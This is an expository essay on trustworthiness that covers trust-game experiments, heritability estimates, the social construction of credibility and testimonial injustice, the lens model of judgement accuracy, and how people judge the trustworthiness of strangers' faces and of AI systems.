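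The participants also rated how reliably they keep promises, repay loans and tell the truth. They gave themselves an average of 9.3 out of 11, but about half of them kept all the money. The ratings had a correlation of 0.23 with returning the money.

Levine and colleagues then compared guilt-proneness with the Big Five, the broad traits that personality psychologists most often measure. Among 139 people in a laboratory, guilt-proneness correlated only weakly with returning lottery tickets in a trust game (0.17), but the correlations for agreeableness (0.10) and conscientiousness (0.02) were weaker still. Guilt-proneness also predicted conduct better than the Big Five in a game where being trustworthy meant telling the truth. The data best fitted the explanation that guilt-prone people felt more responsible for the other player. Expecting to feel guilty about keeping the money didn't account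 for the result.

A further experiment tried to separate trustworthiness from generosity, which trust games tend to mix up. The 402 participants learned that the other player had passed them either all of his $20 or only $2. Guilt-prone people returned a larger share than others when he had passed everything, but not when he had passed $2. If they were simply more generous, they should have returned more in both cases. However, as Levine and colleagues acknowledge, guilt-prone participants may have felt that they owed nothing to someone stingy enough to keep $18 for himself.

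Generosity is a bigger problem for honesty-humility, a trait covering sincerity, fairness and lack of greed in a rival six-factor model of personality. People who score high on it return more in trust games, but Levine and colleagues cite earlier work by Isabel Thielmann and Benjamin Hilbig, who found that they do so because they are unconditionally kind and give more money away whether or not anyone has trusted them.

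The meta-analysis by Thielmann and colleagues pools 3,523 results from 770 studies, covering 51 personality traits and six economic games, including the trust game. The overall correlations between a trait and prosocial behaviour, meaning behaviour that benefits others, ranged from −0.18 to 0.26. A correlation of 0.26 means that the trait accounts for about 7% of the variation in how people behave (0.26² ≈ 0.07). If two people are picked at random, the one who scores higher on that trait will behave more prosocially about 58% of the time.

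Correlations of this size can be useful to an insurer or a large employer, who makes thousands of decisions about people, but they are little help to someone choosing one babysitter. They are also well below the correlation of about 0.40 between behavior in different games, so how someone behaves in one game seems to predict how they will behave in another better than any of these personality scores.

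### What a code of conduct changed

In their last experiment, Levine and colleagues tried to change people's conduct directly. They recruited 552 online workers who scored in either the top or the bottom third for guilt-proneness. Half read a "code of conduct" for the website, stating that they had a responsibility to others and should treat them responsibly. They also had to type a promise to act responsibly that day. The rest read instructions to do what was best for themselves. Everyone then played the trust game as trustee.

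About 74% of people who read the code returned money, compared with 50% of those who read the self-interested instructions. Among people who scored low in guilt-proneness, the rates were 63% and 39%, and among those who scored high, they were 86% and 61%. The few sentences people read therefore made about as much difference as whether they scored in the top or bottom third for guilt-proneness.

No group read a neutral text, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from the code and how much from the encouragement to be selfish. The first study's participants came from the same website and read neither text, and 51% of them returned money, almost exactly the figure for the self-interested group. That suggests the code caused most of the difference, although the stakes were different and the last experiment left out everyone with middling guilt-proneness.

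The code contained no rule about returning money, so the results don't show that people become more trustworthy when they know the rule. Participants had to decide for themselves whether acting responsibly included sharing with a stranger. Most of them had also just made a promise, which may have influenced them more than anything they read. A better test would give one group a specific rule, such as "return at least half", and compare it with a group that read something irrelevant.

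The result also doesn't show that the code changed anyone's disposition. Someone who always keeps her promises may see nothing wrong with keeping a windfall, but return half once she has promised to act responsibly. Her conduct changes because a rule now applies to her, even though she is no more inclined to follow rules than before. This is a reason to make the rule clear before judging whether someone is trustworthy. Otherwise an observer may mistake uncertainty about what the rule requires for a willingness to break it.

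### Twin studies

Researchers estimate the heritability of trustworthiness by comparing identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share half on average. If both kinds of twins have equally similar upbringings, any extra resemblance between identical twins is due to genes. In the simplest calculation, heritability is twice the difference between the correlation for identical twins and the correlation for fraternal twins. It measures how much of the variation among people in a population is associated with genetic differences, so a heritability of 20% doesn't mean that a fifth of any one person's trustworthiness comes from their genes.

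In *Heritability of cooperative behavior in the trust game* (2008), Cesarini, Dawes and colleagues studied Swedish and American twins and estimated the heritability of the share that trustees returned at 17% in one sample and 18% in the other. In *The Heritability of Trust and Trustworthiness Depends on the Measure of Trust* (2021), Kettlewell and Tymula asked 1,120 Australian twins what they would return for every amount they might receive, and estimated heritability at 23%.

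The Australian estimate is uncertain because the correlation was 0.214 between identical twins and 0.168 between fraternal twins, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Doubling the difference gives a heritability of only 9%. Kettlewell and Tymula reached 23% with a model that leaves out the effect of shared upbringing. Leaving it out also raises the Swedish and American estimates to around 30%. The journal version of their study, *Heritability across different domains of trust* (Kettlewell and Tymula, 2024), reports heritabilities from 1% to 37% for four measures of trust and trustworthiness, so the estimate also depends heavily on what researchers measure.

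The low correlation between identical twins is more informative than any of these estimates. Identical twins have the same genes and usually grew up in the same home, but they resemble each other only slightly in how much they return to a stranger. Most of the variation must therefore come from experiences that twins don't share and from measurement noise, since even the same person doesn't always make the same choice when she plays again.

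## How a perception of trustworthiness is socially made

Nobody can observe a disposition directly, so people judge whether a stranger is trustworthy from features their society has taught them to notice and from what others say about him. In that sense perceived trustworthiness is "socially constructed", but writers have used the term for several claims, some much stronger than others.

### What "socially constructed" means

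Hacking noted in *The Social Construction of What?* (1999) that people who call something socially constructed usually start by claiming that it wasn't inevitable, because history and social forces shaped it. Many go on to say that it is bad and that we would be better off without it, but neither claim follows from the first. The first claim is modest when applied to perceived trustworthiness. If a village thinks its blacksmith is honest, that opinion came from things like gossip and local ideas about how honest men behave, and the village might have thought differently of the same man under different customs.

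Hacking also asks whether the thing itself is constructed or only the idea of it. One of his examples is a book on the social construction of women refugees. The book was about the classification "woman refugee", which lawyers, social workers and activists in Canada had helped to shape, rather than the familiar fact that social events force women to flee their countries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalistic Approaches to Social Construction* (2008) makes a similar point about the astronomer Ptolemy, who constructed a theory in which the universe revolves around the Earth without constructing such a universe. Likewise, people can build up a swindler's reputation for honesty without making him honest.

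A judgement can be socially made and still be true. A bank's opinion of a borrower depends on forms, credit agencies and lending rules that people invented, and it may still predict quite well whether he will repay. It matters whether the bank would have judged a different sort of person differently. If it would have heard about any earlier defaults and thought less of him, its opinion depends partly on his conduct. A bank that lends to anyone with the right surname would have reached the same opinion however he had behaved.

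Society can affect both a person's reputation and his trustworthiness, but in different ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia separates causal construction, in which social activity produces something, from constitutive construction, in which social activity is part of what it is to be that thing. John Searle's example of the second is a cocktail party, which is only a cocktail party if people think of it as one. Reputation is also constructed in this second way, because having a good reputation consists in other people thinking well of you. But a cashier who steals whenever the camera is off is dishonest even if the whole town admires him, because trustworthiness depends on what he is disposed to do. His upbringing may have caused his dishonesty, and so may other people's opinions of him, but only if they changed that disposition. People do sometimes change in response to how others classify them,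 which Hacking calls a looping effect.

Hacking adds that there is little point in calling something socially constructed unless people take it for granted. The Federal Reserve and reputations are obviously products of history, so calling them socially constructed adds little. An honest face is a more interesting case, because its honesty can seem plainly visible.

### Learned impressions

A listener often has to decide on the spot whether to believe a stranger. Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, argues that listeners need social stereotypes as shortcuts for this, and that using them can be entirely proper or seriously misleading, depending on the stereotype. One of her examples is accent, which suggests a speaker's class, region and education. An accent tends to raise or lower the speaker's credibility only a little. That will rarely persuade anyone of something absurd, but it is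 sometimes enough to decide whether the listener believes him.

People in the same society also tend to agree about which strangers look trustworthy, even though these impressions are often inaccurate. This agreement is puzzling if people learn only from their own experience. Someone who had a kind teacher may come to trust people who look like that teacher, but other people had different teachers. *The cultural learning account of first impressions* (Cook, Eggleston and Over, 2022) suggests that people make the same mistakes because they are exposed to the same storybooks, films and propaganda. For instance, antisemitic propaganda taught its audience to associate certain facial features with greed.

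Children begin to associate glasses with intelligence at about three to five years old, around the age at which they begin to agree with others about who looks trustworthy. Some researchers had argued that this is too early for such impressions to be learned from society. But glasses have existed for less than 800 years, so children must learn that association somehow. This undermines the argument from age, though it doesn't prove that children also learn which faces to trust.

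Cook and colleagues also cite a comparison between American undergraduates and the Tsimane', an isolated people in Bolivia. When both groups rated white faces for warmth and dominance, the undergraduates agreed closely with one another, while the Tsimane' hardly agreed at all. In other experiments, researchers paired unfamiliar faces with good or bad deeds, such as giving a balloon to a child who had lost hers. Participants later judged the faces linked to good deeds more trustworthy, along with new faces that looked similar.

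The main evidence against the view that these impressions are learned comes from babies. Seven-month-olds, who have seen very few films, pay more attention to faces that American adults find trustworthy. Cook and colleagues reply that the trustworthy faces in these studies also looked slightly happy and the untrustworthy ones slightly angry, so the babies may have been responding to expressions. That is a good reason to doubt the studies, but it isn't evidence that the impressions are learned. Their account also doesn't easily explain the finding that people around the world think adults with babyish faces are naive. They suggest that an inborn response to infants steers what people learn about such faces, so they accept that culture isn't the only cause.

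### Rank and income

Steven Shapin's *A Social History of Truth* (1994) describes a society in which rank openly affected whom people believed. The founders of the Royal Society, England's first lasting scientific academy, took as their motto *Nullius in verba*, "on no man's word". But they couldn't repeat every experiment or visit every country that travellers described, so they had to decide whose word to take.

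Shapin argues that natural philosophers in seventeenth-century England mostly took the word of gentlemen. The historian Keith Thomas sets out Shapin's reasoning in his London Review of Books review of Shapin's book, *A Social History of Truth*. Seventeenth-century writers thought that merchants lied for profit and that foreigners were insincere. They thought common people observed badly and, like women, depended too much on others to speak freely. A gentleman was supposed to have the wealth and independence to tell the truth, and accusing him of lying could lead to a fatal duel. An online summary of the book puts the number of gentlemen in 1600 at about 16,000 in a population of 4 million, or 0.4%.

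The convention of believing gentlemen made some sense. A rich man has less to gain from a small lie than a poor man, and a servant may say whatever his master wants to hear. But it meant believing a whole class without checking whether a particular gentleman was honest, and it had little to do with competence. When Antoni van Leeuwenhoek, a draper in Delft, saw tiny animals swimming in pond water through his microscope, he had eight respected local people vouch for him, most of them clergymen and lawyers with no technical expertise.

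The chemist Robert Boyle, a rich earl's son, benefited from the same convention. His paid assistants built his apparatus, carried out many of his experiments, and sometimes wrote the reports. Once, to find out whether water that had been heated would freeze faster, he sent a servant to watch in the cold because he was too delicate to do it himself. Readers believed the result partly because Boyle was a gentleman, although he hadn't seen it happen. When an experiment failed, he could easily blame the assistants.

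Thomas thinks Shapin overstates the importance of rank. In one of Shapin's examples, a mathematician reported that pewter bottles lowered into the sea came back up with their sides squashed, while divers said they felt no extra weight under water. Boyle believed the mathematician. Shapin puts this down to the divers' low status, but Thomas replies that Boyle gave plausible reasons for his choice and was right about the pressure. Thomas also points out that writers of the time often associated honesty with simple people, and flattery with courtiers. Rank was clearly important, but people also accepted the word of witnesses who weren't gentlemen. Shapin himself lists other things that counted in a report's favour, including its plausibility, the witness's skill and the number of witnesses.

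A small experiment suggests that wealth still affects trust. In *Are Rich People Perceived as More Trustworthy?*, Qi, Li and Du (2018) showed 33 students in China a series of faces, each paired with a monthly income of either at most 2,000 yuan or more than 10,000. The students rated how trustworthy each person looked and then chose how much of 10 yuan to send them in a version of the trust game that quadrupled the amount sent. The partners were imaginary, and the researchers varied which faces had a high income, so differences between the faces can't explain the effect of income.

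The students sent an average of 5.19 yuan to high-income partners and 4.89 to low-income ones. This gap of 0.30 yuan was smaller than the gap of 1.22 between faces that other people had rated as trustworthy and untrustworthy. A high income also improved the trustworthiness ratings of white faces but had no clear effect on those of Asian faces. In a separate experiment with 32 students, labelling the faces with rich countries (Norway and Singapore) or poorer ones (Ukraine and Vietnam) made no clear difference to the ratings or the amounts sent.

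Qi and colleagues offer two explanations for the effect of income. The students may have treated income as a sign of ability, which people often count as part of trustworthiness. Or they may have thought that a rich partner would care less about keeping a few yuan. The second could be a sensible guess about this game even if the students didn't believe that rich people are more honest when a lot of money is at stake. The study had few participants, all of them students, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

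### Ten reports from one customer

Most of what people believe about a stranger's honesty comes from other people. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (2025), describe how such judgements spread. Their model concerns AI systems, but it applies equally well to people. A primary cue comes directly from the system or person being judged, such as the result of a test someone runs herself. A secondary cue comes from another person's judgement, such as a review or a certificate. Anyone who reaches a judgement can pass it on, and it becomes part of the evidence for someone else's.

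Secondary cues save a lot of work, since few people have the time or skill to test everything themselves. But they can mislead when the person who supplies them lies, is mistaken or leaves something out. Schlicker and colleagues give the fraudulent data in the Volkswagen emissions scandal as an example of deliberate deception. People's standards can also differ. If Alice recommends a builder because he finishes on time, and Bob mainly wants safe wiring, her recommendation may be sincere and accurate but of little use to him.

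Repetition causes a further problem because several reports can come from a single source. Suppose Bob thinks the builder is equally likely to be honest or dishonest. He also thinks a customer would praise an honest builder 80% of the time and a dishonest one 40% of the time, since dishonest builders fool many of their customers. Praise from one customer is then twice as likely if the builder is honest, so it doubles the odds that he is, from 1:1 to 2:1. Praise from *k* customers who judged him independently raises the odds to 2*ᵏ*:1.

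Bob now hears ten neighbours call the builder honest. How much he should believe them depends on where they got their opinions.

| Source of the ten reports | Chance that the builder is honest |
|---|---|
| Ten customers who judged independently | 99.9% |
| Two customers, whose opinions the others repeated | 80% |
| One customer, whose opinion the others repeated | 67% |
| The builder's brother, who would praise him regardless | 50% |

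The neighbours needn't be lying in any of these cases. Nine of them may have honestly repeated what they heard, and each may have become more confident after finding that the others agreed.

If Bob doesn't know where the opinions came from, he should be surprisingly cautious. Suppose he thinks there is a 50% chance that all ten neighbours judged the builder independently and a 50% chance that they are repeating one customer. The chance of hearing ten favourable reports is then ½(0.8¹⁰ + 0.8), or about 0.454, if the builder is honest, and ½(0.4¹⁰ + 0.4), or about 0.200, if he isn't. That makes the builder about 69% likely to be honest, barely more than if Bob had heard from one customer. Even if Bob had been 90% sure at first that the reports were independent, the figure would only be about 82%. Ten customers of an honest builder would usually include a couple of dissatisfied ones, so complete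 agreement is a sign that the neighbours have been talking to each other.

Ratings and certificates can make one piece of evidence look like several. An average of a thousand star ratings is less informative if most reviewers saw the current average before adding their own. A certifying body adds new evidence when it runs its own tests, but Schlicker and colleagues note that it may also rely on figures from the system's designer, who may have reported overall accuracy but not how many important cases the system misses. Managers may then adopt the system because of the certificate, and employees may trust it because the managers did. Employees who treat the certificate and the managers' approval as separate reasons for confidence may be counting the designer's figures twice.

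### Distrust of the trustworthy

The same processes can make people distrust someone who deserves to be believed. Fricker calls it a credibility deficit when a speaker gets less credibility than they should, and a testimonial injustice when prejudice is the cause. In one of her examples, a philosopher looks up an academic online, finds him listed under medical sciences and takes him for a medic, though he is an ethicist who works in a medical department. The philosopher therefore gives his criticism of a theory in her field less weight than it deserves. Her mistake creates a credibility deficit, but it isn't a testimonial injustice and wouldn't be even if her search had been careless.

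Tom Robinson's trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird* is Fricker's central example of unjust disbelief. The evidence shows that whoever beat his accuser, Mayella Ewell, led with his left fist, but Robinson's left arm has been disabled since a boyhood accident. The jurors convict him anyway. Fricker thinks they sincerely believe he is guilty, and that this is why his lawyer, Atticus Finch, murmurs "In the name of God, believe him" instead of asking them to acquit a man they know to be innocent.

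Their prejudice also affects how they interpret what Robinson does. When Ewell grabbed him, he could have pushed her away, stayed still or run. Pushing her away or staying still would have looked like assault, so he ran, and the prosecutor treats that as a sign of guilt. When he explains that he used to help her with chores because he felt sorry for her, he offends white listeners who think a black man has no business pitying a white woman. The jurors are doing more than giving too little weight to good evidence. If running away makes guilt more likely, not running away must make it less likely, so it is inconsistent to count both against him. Robinson can't correct their opinion by behaving honestly, because they have already decided what his behaviour means.

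Robinson says he ran because he was scared, and he was right to expect that white people wouldn't believe him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust separates two questions: when oppressed people are justified in distrusting others, and how privileged people can overcome their misplaced distrust of the oppressed.

Being distrusted is also a harm in itself. D'Cruz (2017), in *Featured Philosopher*, describes distrust as an emotional withdrawal from relying on someone because one sees him as malevolent, incompetent or lacking integrity. A woman who doesn't ask a friend for a lift because he is busy has chosen not to rely on him, but she doesn't distrust him. If she refuses a lift because she thinks he would rob her, she has accused him, at least in her own mind, and if he is honest he has good reason to feel insulted. D'Cruz argues that people who distrust others without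 good grounds can end up unfairly excluding them from ordinary life.

D'Cruz also argues that distrust tends to perpetuate itself. Suppose a shopkeeper wrongly suspects a teenager of stealing and follows him around the shop. This makes him nervous, and she takes his nervousness as confirmation. If he later applies for a job at the till, she turns him down, so she never sees him handle money honestly. Had she wrongly trusted a thief, the missing stock might have alerted her. Mistaken distrust is harder to discover than mistaken trust because the distrustful person avoids the dealings that would prove her wrong. D'Cruz therefore recommends "humble trust", which includes being sceptical of one's own feelings of distrust and curious about who might respond well to being trusted.

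### Unearned credibility

Prejudice can also give people more credibility than they deserve, and philosophers disagree about whether this is an injustice too. Fricker thinks it usually isn't, because believing a speaker too much doesn't insult him as a knower. In her view, listeners should believe each speaker as far as the evidence supports him. They don't need to share out credibility fairly, because it isn't scarce the way money is.

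Fricker accepts that being believed too readily can still harm a speaker. For example, patients may ask an overworked family doctor questions that only a specialist could answer, and trust his replies more than he would like. She also makes one exception to her view that such excess trust is not a testimonial injustice. Her example is a boy from a ruling elite whom everyone believes too readily, partly because of his accent and confident manner, and who grows up closed-minded and unable to take criticism as a result. She thinks he has probably suffered a kind of testimonial injustice, but only from the accumulation of many such occasions, none of which wrongs him by itself.

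*Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods* (2018) defends the opposing view that credibility can be a finite good, and that both too little and too much of it can wrong people. Robinson's trial seems to support this. Fricker herself calls it a zero-sum contest between his word and a white girl's. Their accounts contradict each other, so a juror who is 90% sure that she is telling the truth can be at most 10% sure that Robinson is.

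Fricker's other main example, from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*, has the same structure. Marge Sherwood rightly suspects that Tom Ripley has murdered Dickie Greenleaf, but Dickie's father has come to like Ripley and dismisses her with "Marge, there's female intuition, and then there are facts." He can't take her suspicion seriously without trusting Ripley less, so in trusting Ripley he also wrongly distrusts her.

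Fricker could reply that the person wronged in both cases is the one who isn't believed, so a credibility deficit is still what makes it an injustice. That seems right about who the victim is, but it doesn't show that the excess is harmless, because the jurors can't give Robinson the credibility he deserves without lowering Ewell's. When speakers don't contradict each other, one can have too much credibility without anyone else losing any, as with the family doctor. The people most at risk are then his patients, who may act on advice he isn't qualified to give.

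## How cues link the perception to the disposition

Nobody can observe a disposition directly, so even an employer who has watched a cashier for 200 days has to infer whether he is trustworthy. Schlicker and colleagues compare trustworthiness with intelligence, which psychologists also can't observe directly, so they estimate it from test scores. Likewise, a hospital can count a diagnostic system's errors on 5,000 old scans, but the count is only evidence of how the system will do on new ones.

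The trustor has to rely on cues, which are any observable features from which she infers trustworthiness. Her accuracy depends on how much the cues reveal and how she uses them.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) reviewed earlier research on why people trust others and reduced the characteristics it listed, as many as ten in some studies, to three. Ability is skill in a particular domain. A company might trust an analyst with technical work but not with an important customer. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the trustor for reasons other than profit, as when a mentor helps a younger colleague without having to. Integrity is keeping to principles that the trustor finds acceptable. Mayer and colleagues added the last condition because otherwise someone who consistently pursued profit at all costs would have high integrity.

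Integrity is the closest of the three to following known rules, but it isn't quite the same. A vegetarian may find a butcher's principles unacceptable and still correctly judge that he will follow hygiene regulations.

A person can have ability, benevolence or integrity without having all three. A mentor with plenty of skill and integrity but no attachment to an employee might report the mistakes she confides in him if that helps the company. A kind but inept mentor might damage her career by telling the wrong people. Mayer and colleagues also describe a manager who treats others badly but gives one favourite employee resources at their expense. The favourite has good evidence of his benevolence towards her, but she may wonder how long it will be before he betrays her too. They leave open whether she will trust him.

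It is less clear how far people separate these qualities in machines. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) reports an estimated correlation of 0.97 between people's ratings of an AI system's benevolence and its integrity, and the researchers therefore stopped treating the two as separate. But *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports some separation among 270 Reddit users who rated an AI assistant. Those who thought it more human-like also tended to think it more benevolent, but not reliably higher in integrity or ability, once the analysis controlled for perceived intelligence. The first result suggests a risk for anyone relying on an assistant to follow rules, because users who find it kind may assume without further evidence that it is also principled.

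### The lens model

The best-known account of how cues connect a judgement to a fact is the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik published in 1952. Suppose a lender rates many applicants on how reliably they will repay. The model has how reliably they actually repay on one side, her ratings on the other, and the cues she can see, such as payment history, occupation and clothes, between them like a lens. Each cue correlates to some degree with repayment and with her ratings, and the two correlations can be very different.

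To analyse her accuracy, researchers fit two formulas, each a weighted sum of the same cues. One predicts repayment and the other predicts her ratings. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, give the equation that connects them:

r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√((1 − R_e²)(1 − R_s²))

| Symbol | What it measures | In the lender's case |
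|---|---|---|
| r_a | Accuracy: the correlation between the judgements and the facts | How closely her ratings follow actual repayment |
| R_e | Predictability: how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the facts | How much the cues reveal about repayment |
| R_s | Consistency: how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the judgements | How steadily she applies her own weights |
| G | Matching: the correlation between the two formulas' predictions | How close her weights come to the right ones |
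| C | The correlation between what the two formulas fail to predict | Whether she notices something useful that the formulas leave out |

The equation comes from splitting both repayment and her ratings into a part that the cues predict and a remainder. If repayment and her ratings each have a standard deviation of 1, the predicted parts have standard deviations of R_e and R_s and a correlation of G, and the product of these three numbers is the first term. The remainders have standard deviations of √(1 − R_e²) and √(1 − R_s²) and a correlation of C, and their product is the second term. There are no other terms because fitting the formulas leaves each remainder uncorrelated with any weighted sum of the cues, including both predicted parts.

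C is usually small. When it is zero, accuracy is G·R_e·R_s. Since G and R_s can't exceed 1, accuracy can't exceed R_e, so even a skilled judge will be inaccurate if the cues are uninformative.

An interviewer who judges applicants' honesty from their handshakes and clothes might have R_e = 0.4, R_s = 0.9 and G = 0.3, which gives an accuracy of 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.3, or about 0.11. A lender who relies mainly on payment records might have R_e = 0.8, R_s = 0.8 and G = 0.9, which gives about 0.58. If the scores follow bell curves, the interviewer will pick the more honest of two random applicants about 53% of the time, and the lender will pick the more reliable of two random borrowers about 70% of the time.

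The interviewer is the more consistent of the two, which may make her sound more authoritative. But perfect consistency would raise her accuracy only to 0.12, while weighting the cues perfectly would raise it to 0.36.

Agreement between judges can be just as misleading. If a second interviewer uses the same cues and weights, and the two make their lapses independently, their ratings will correlate at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, though each interviewer's ratings correlate at only 0.11 with honesty. Averaging the ratings of a hundred such interviewers would cancel out the lapses but raise accuracy only to about 0.12. The interviewers agree because they weigh the cues alike, whether or not the weights are correct, perhaps because they learned from the same films and gossip.

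People often do much better than the interviewer. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled 259 judgement tasks and found an average accuracy of 0.55, with G, R_s and R_e all around 0.80. A formula that applied the judges' own weights without lapses would have averaged 0.64. Matching was worse in tasks with more than three cues (0.71) than in tasks with two or three (0.88), so extra information can make it harder to weigh the cues well. Consistency was almost unrelated to predictability (0.08), so a consistent judge doesn't necessarily have good evidence.

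### Why people are bad at spotting lies

Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, used the equation to settle a dispute about lie detection. People do little better than chance at it, either because they rely on the wrong cues (a low G) or because liars give few useful ones (a low R_e). Hartwig and Bond pooled 59 analyses that predicted lying from several cues, and 30 that predicted whom observers would judge to be lying. With C set to zero, the result was:

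0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

Observers' accuracy depends on how well the cues predict the truth (R_e), how well the cues predict observers' judgments (R_s), and how closely those two sets of predictions match (G). Observers rely on roughly the right cues, but the cues are weak. The estimate of 0.93 for G is uncertain because Hartwig and Bond calculated it from accuracy, R_e and R_s instead of measuring it directly. G falls to between 0.73 and 0.86 if C, the correlation between the parts of the truth and of the judgments that the cues don't explain, is as large as in other research. Even then, R_e limits accuracy far more than the other two factors.

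The high G is surprising because people's stated beliefs about lying are often wrong. In 51 of 58 countries, the most commonly named sign of lying involved the liar's gaze, yet looking away correlates only 0.05 with lying. People seem to rely on gaze less than they report. Seeming competent matters more. It correlates −0.59 with being judged a liar but −0.02 with actually lying, though the second figure comes from only three studies with 90 people in total. Observers seem to let an impression of ability affect their judgement of honesty.

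In many of these experiments, people lied because the researchers told them to. The results therefore concern whether someone is lying at that moment, not whether they are generally honest. Other cues might reveal general honesty better.

### Four conditions of accuracy

Schlicker and colleagues' Trustworthiness Assessment Model adapts the lens model and the psychologist David Funder's work on how people judge personality. An accurate judgement requires cues that are relevant and available, and a trustor who detects them and uses them properly. Relevance and availability affect R_e in the equation, while detection and use affect G and R_s.

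A cue is relevant if it tracks the disposition. An employer who hires a treasurer for his confident voice is using an irrelevant cue if embezzlers sound as confident as honest treasurers. A human name and a friendly manner are also irrelevant cues to what an AI system can do, because designers can give them to any system, yet people often trust human-like systems more.

Relevant cues may be unavailable. Parents hiring a nanny would learn a lot from seeing how she treats the children when no other adult is around, but they usually can't. Someone choosing an AI system might want to know the quality of its training data, but the company may not publish this.

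An available cue doesn't help someone who misses it. An employer might skim a reference and overlook the sentence about missing money. A company might disclose its training data behind a faint link that hardly anyone notices. People also look for different things, so a user who cares about privacy may read the terms of service and find a clause that other users accept without reading.

The remaining condition is utilization, which is interpreting a cue correctly and giving it the right weight. A manager who distrusts a colleague of ten years over one missed deadline gives that deadline too much weight. Schlicker and colleagues report that, when non-experts judge machines, a few personal experiences seem to influence them more than large-scale tests do. Suppose a skin-cancer detector was right in 95% of 10,000 test cases and is then wrong in two of a user's first five. If her cases resemble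 the test cases, adding them lowers the detector's estimated accuracy only to 94.98%.

But her cases may be different. In another of Schlicker and colleagues' examples, a system classifies 95% of melanomas correctly on light skin and 80% on dark skin. The chance of two failures in five cases is about 2% at 95% accuracy and 20% at 80% accuracy. If most of the test patients had light skin and she has dark skin, her five cases are good evidence that the headline figure doesn't apply to her. People who seem to use a cue poorly sometimes have reasonable doubts about its relevance.

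Schlicker and colleagues also treat actual trustworthiness as relative to the trustor's standards. A novice might reasonably count a system with 85% accuracy as trustworthy because it is more accurate than his own judgement, while an expert might require 95%. It is clearer to say that the system has the same disposition in both cases but meets only the novice's standard. Otherwise, a system would become more trustworthy whenever a user lowered her standards.

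When AI writes computer code, the cues available to reviewers change. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), reviewers chose from lists the cues that affect their initial trust in a proposed change. They chose an average of 4.33 cues for human-written changes and 3.76 for AI-written ones. For AI-written changes, 57.5% chose the expertise of the person who prompted the AI, while 32.3% chose the tool's reputation. This suggests that many reviewers look for a competent human behind the code. But these are self-reports, and the research on gaze and lying shows that people can be wrong about which cues they use.

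### Warranted cues

Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, ask which cues a company should show its users. They call a cue warranted if the company uses it truthfully, it reflects the system's actual trustworthiness, and it leads the intended users to trust the system about as much as they should.

An app that suggests diagnoses might display the words "92% accurate". The figure is truthful if the company measured it honestly, but users can't assume it did, because companies can fake cues. The figure is relevant if the test patients resembled the app's users. A figure from hospital patients may mean little for people at home with a cough. Even a truthful and relevant figure can mislead users who take it to mean that each diagnosis, however rare the disease, has a 92% chance of being right.

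Explanations can fail in the same way. Some users assume a system is capable because it explains its answers, without considering what the explanation says. An explanation might therefore be a warranted cue for doctors, who can check it against what they know, but not for their patients. Liao and Sundar expect a cue to work better if its audience is able and motivated to think about it carefully, or if it doesn't prompt a misleading rule of thumb.

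They suggest testing a cue by varying the quality of the underlying system and measuring whether users' trust changes with it. This is a good test of whether the cue carries information, but it doesn't fully test the third condition, because users might trust the better version slightly more than the worse one and still trust both far too much.

### Calibration and discrimination

A trustor can be right on average (calibration) without being able to tell trustworthy people from untrustworthy ones (discrimination), and the reverse is also possible. Suppose 70 of 100 loan applicants would repay, and two lenders estimate each applicant's chance of repaying.

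| Lender | Estimate for each of the 70 who would repay | Estimate for each of the 30 who wouldn't | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Bob | 60% | 20% | 48% |

Alice is perfectly calibrated, since 70% of the people she rates at 70% would repay, but she can't tell the applicants who would repay from those who wouldn't. Bob separates the two groups perfectly but is much too pessimistic about repayment.

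If a lender makes $20 on each repaid loan and loses $40 on each default, a loan is worth making when the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. Alice lends to everyone and makes $200. Bob is better at telling who will repay, but he lends to nobody and makes nothing. If he learns that the applicants he rates at 60% always repay, he can lend to all 70 of them and make $1,400. Alice can't improve unless she gets better cues or uses her current ones better. The accuracy score in the lens model measures only discrimination, because a correlation stays the same if a judge rates everyone 20 points too low. A judge with a high score can therefore still trust people too much or too little.

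Users of AI systems face the same problem with individual answers. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time and a user accepts 80 of its 100 answers, chosen at random. Her acceptance rate matches the system's accuracy, but on average she accepts 16 wrong answers and rejects 16 right ones. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) defines overtrust as relying on a system when it is wrong, and disuse as failing to rely on it when it is right. The user does both, and trusting the system more would reduce her disuse but increase her overtrust. She needs a way to recognise which answers are wrong.

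People discriminate poorly between truths and lies. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo's *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006) pools results from 24,483 judges, who correctly classified 61% of true statements and 47% of lies. They therefore believed 53% of the lies, only eight percentage points below the rate for truths. If half the statements were true, they would believe 57% of all statements, which is slightly too many. If nine in ten were true, as may be more realistic in everyday life, the same rates would make them far too suspicious. They would be right about 60% of the time, while someone who believed everything would be right 90% of the time without detecting any lies.

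## How well people judge trustworthiness from faces

Judgments of faces are the most direct test of how far perceived trustworthiness differs from actual trustworthiness. Researchers can record whether someone returns money in a trust game, show his photograph to strangers, and compare their judgments with what he did. They can also alter the photograph and see whether people treat him differently, even though his behavior hasn't changed.

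### Fast impressions and partial agreement

People judge a face almost at once. Willis and Todorov (2006), in *First impressions*, showed participants unfamiliar faces for a tenth of a second and asked them to judge a trait such as trustworthiness or competence. These judgements correlated highly with those made without a time limit, and a longer look didn't significantly increase the correlation.

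People agree less about who looks trustworthy than researchers often suggest. The usual statistic, Cronbach's alpha, measures how stable the *average* rating is, so it rises as more people rate the faces. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* (Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie, 2018) points out that if any two raters' scores correlate at only 0.10, a group of 80 raters will produce an alpha of 0.90, which looks like almost complete agreement.

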